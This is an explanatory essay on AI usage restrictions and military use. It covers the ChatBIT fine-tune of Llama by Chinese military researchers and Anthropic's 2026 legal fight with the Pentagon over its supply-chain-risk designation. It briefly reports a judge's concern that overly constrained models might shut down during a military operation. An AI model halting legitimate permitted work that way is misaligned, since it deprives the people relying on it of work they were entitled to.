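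No single level of openness works for a developer worried about all three uses. Keeping the model on its own servers would help against the pathogen, but the developer might then unknowingly sell access, through a contractor, for automated asylum decisions. Publishing the weights with the dangerous biology removed would not prevent the other two uses.

The asylum case is also difficult because the offender, though easy to find, is part of a government, which may reject a private company's terms or change the law that would otherwise restrain it. Two disputes about military AI have tested what happens when a state wants to do something a developer forbids.

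### Llama and the Chinese army

Llama's terms prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other uses. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military assistant they had made by fine-tuning a Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

In the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that the team wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and later to help with strategic planning and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang identified the base model as Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023. Meta had released only the first LLaMA by then, so the exact version is uncertain. They also found a paper from a state aircraft company about using Llama 2 to train electronic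 warfare strategies, and another about using Llama to process police intelligence.

Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could do little about it. It couldn't recall the weights, and a lawsuit against a military academy in Beijing would have been hopeless. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Meta spokesperson called the alleged role of one outdated American model "irrelevant", given how much China was already investing in AI.

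The evidence of harm was thin, though Meta had an interest in saying so. The researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some other models, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service.

Meta's ban had also covered the American military. In November 2024, within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, and later to allied governments. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reported the policy change alongside the news about ChatBIT.

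The original ban probably constrained American defence contractors, who have lawyers and public contracts, far more than it constrained Chinese researchers. When Meta made the exception, it went from forbidding military use to choosing which armies could have permission for it. That is normally a security-based decision, but Meta made it after releasing the weights to everyone, so it could restrict only users who were willing to comply.

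A stricter release decision in 2023 might not have achieved much either, since China can train its own models. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei says he fears authoritarian governments gaining military superiority through AI more than he fears misuse of open weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. No American licence would apply to that model. Amodei would instead restrict chip sales and large-scale distillation, inputs that the United States has some chance of controlling.

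### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Chinese researchers simply ignored Meta's terms. The Pentagon took Anthropic's seriously enough to demand their removal, and blacklisted the company when it refused.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for national security customers was looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It therefore had little more technical control than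 a developer who has published a model's weights under a licence that restricts their use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

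Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to cases in two courts.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official views on AI. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was relying instead on its distrust of the company.

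The Pentagon's conduct made its professed distrust of Anthropic hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The morning after the formal designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier, but not that it could impose these penalties.

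The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic couldn't interfere with a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

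Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had a reasonable concern about trust, because a customer that depends on a model also depends on whoever trains the next version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation. The Pentagon also had specific complaints. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of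 Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but weak evidence of a plan to interfere with the model. Dependence on future training exists with every AI company, including those that accept all lawful uses. A company that intended sabotage would also have had no reason to argue openly about the contract. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, is right about the uncertainty, but the Pentagon could have removed it by ending the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

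On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The court had not yet decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

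### Who has the standing to decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Many people who dislike his methods might also worry about companies having that power. Nobody elected Anthropic or Meta, and Meta reversed its ban on use by the American military within days, without asking anyone who had relied on it.

The usual defence of a developer's moral rules is that they bind only its own customers, who can go elsewhere. That defence held in this dispute, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. It is weaker when one company is well ahead of the rest, as Anthropic briefly was with Mythos, because its rules then affect everyone who needs the best model.

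Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable in a security assessment, even though it starts from test results and may look more objective. Outsiders also struggle to check these assessments, because developers can't publish every detail of a biological weapons test without helping attackers. Developers have a financial interest in the result, and governments can hide weak reasoning behind secrecy. Michael's case against Anthropic was four pages long, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could disable Claude during an operation.

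Judges are reluctant to second-guess such claims. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should distinguish real expertise from an excuse. That standard is sensible, but judges can apply it only if officials have to show them the evidence.

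AI Frontiers demands confident evidence for restrictions on open models. A similar demand would have helped in the Pentagon dispute, where the feared sabotage was almost entirely speculative. It is harder to apply to a pathogen, because strong evidence might not arrive until the first attack. Amodei's proposed mandatory testing would provide some evidence earlier, and independent reviewers could see the confidential details and publish their conclusions.

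A legislature has the best claim to settle what a government may do with AI. It debates in public, its rules apply to every developer, and voters can replace its members. An "all lawful uses" standard settles little about uses that legislators have not considered, even though it appears to respect that process. If Congress clearly prohibited AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would hardly need its own clause against it, and the Pentagon could not reasonably object to that clause. Legislators could also set the level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model and decide who checks the tests.

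Legislatures are slow, however, and the US Congress has no authority over the Chinese army. A majority may also permit something that a developer finds abhorrent. The developer should then be free to refuse the work, and the government should be free to buy from someone else. In his order, Hegseth went much further and tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military.
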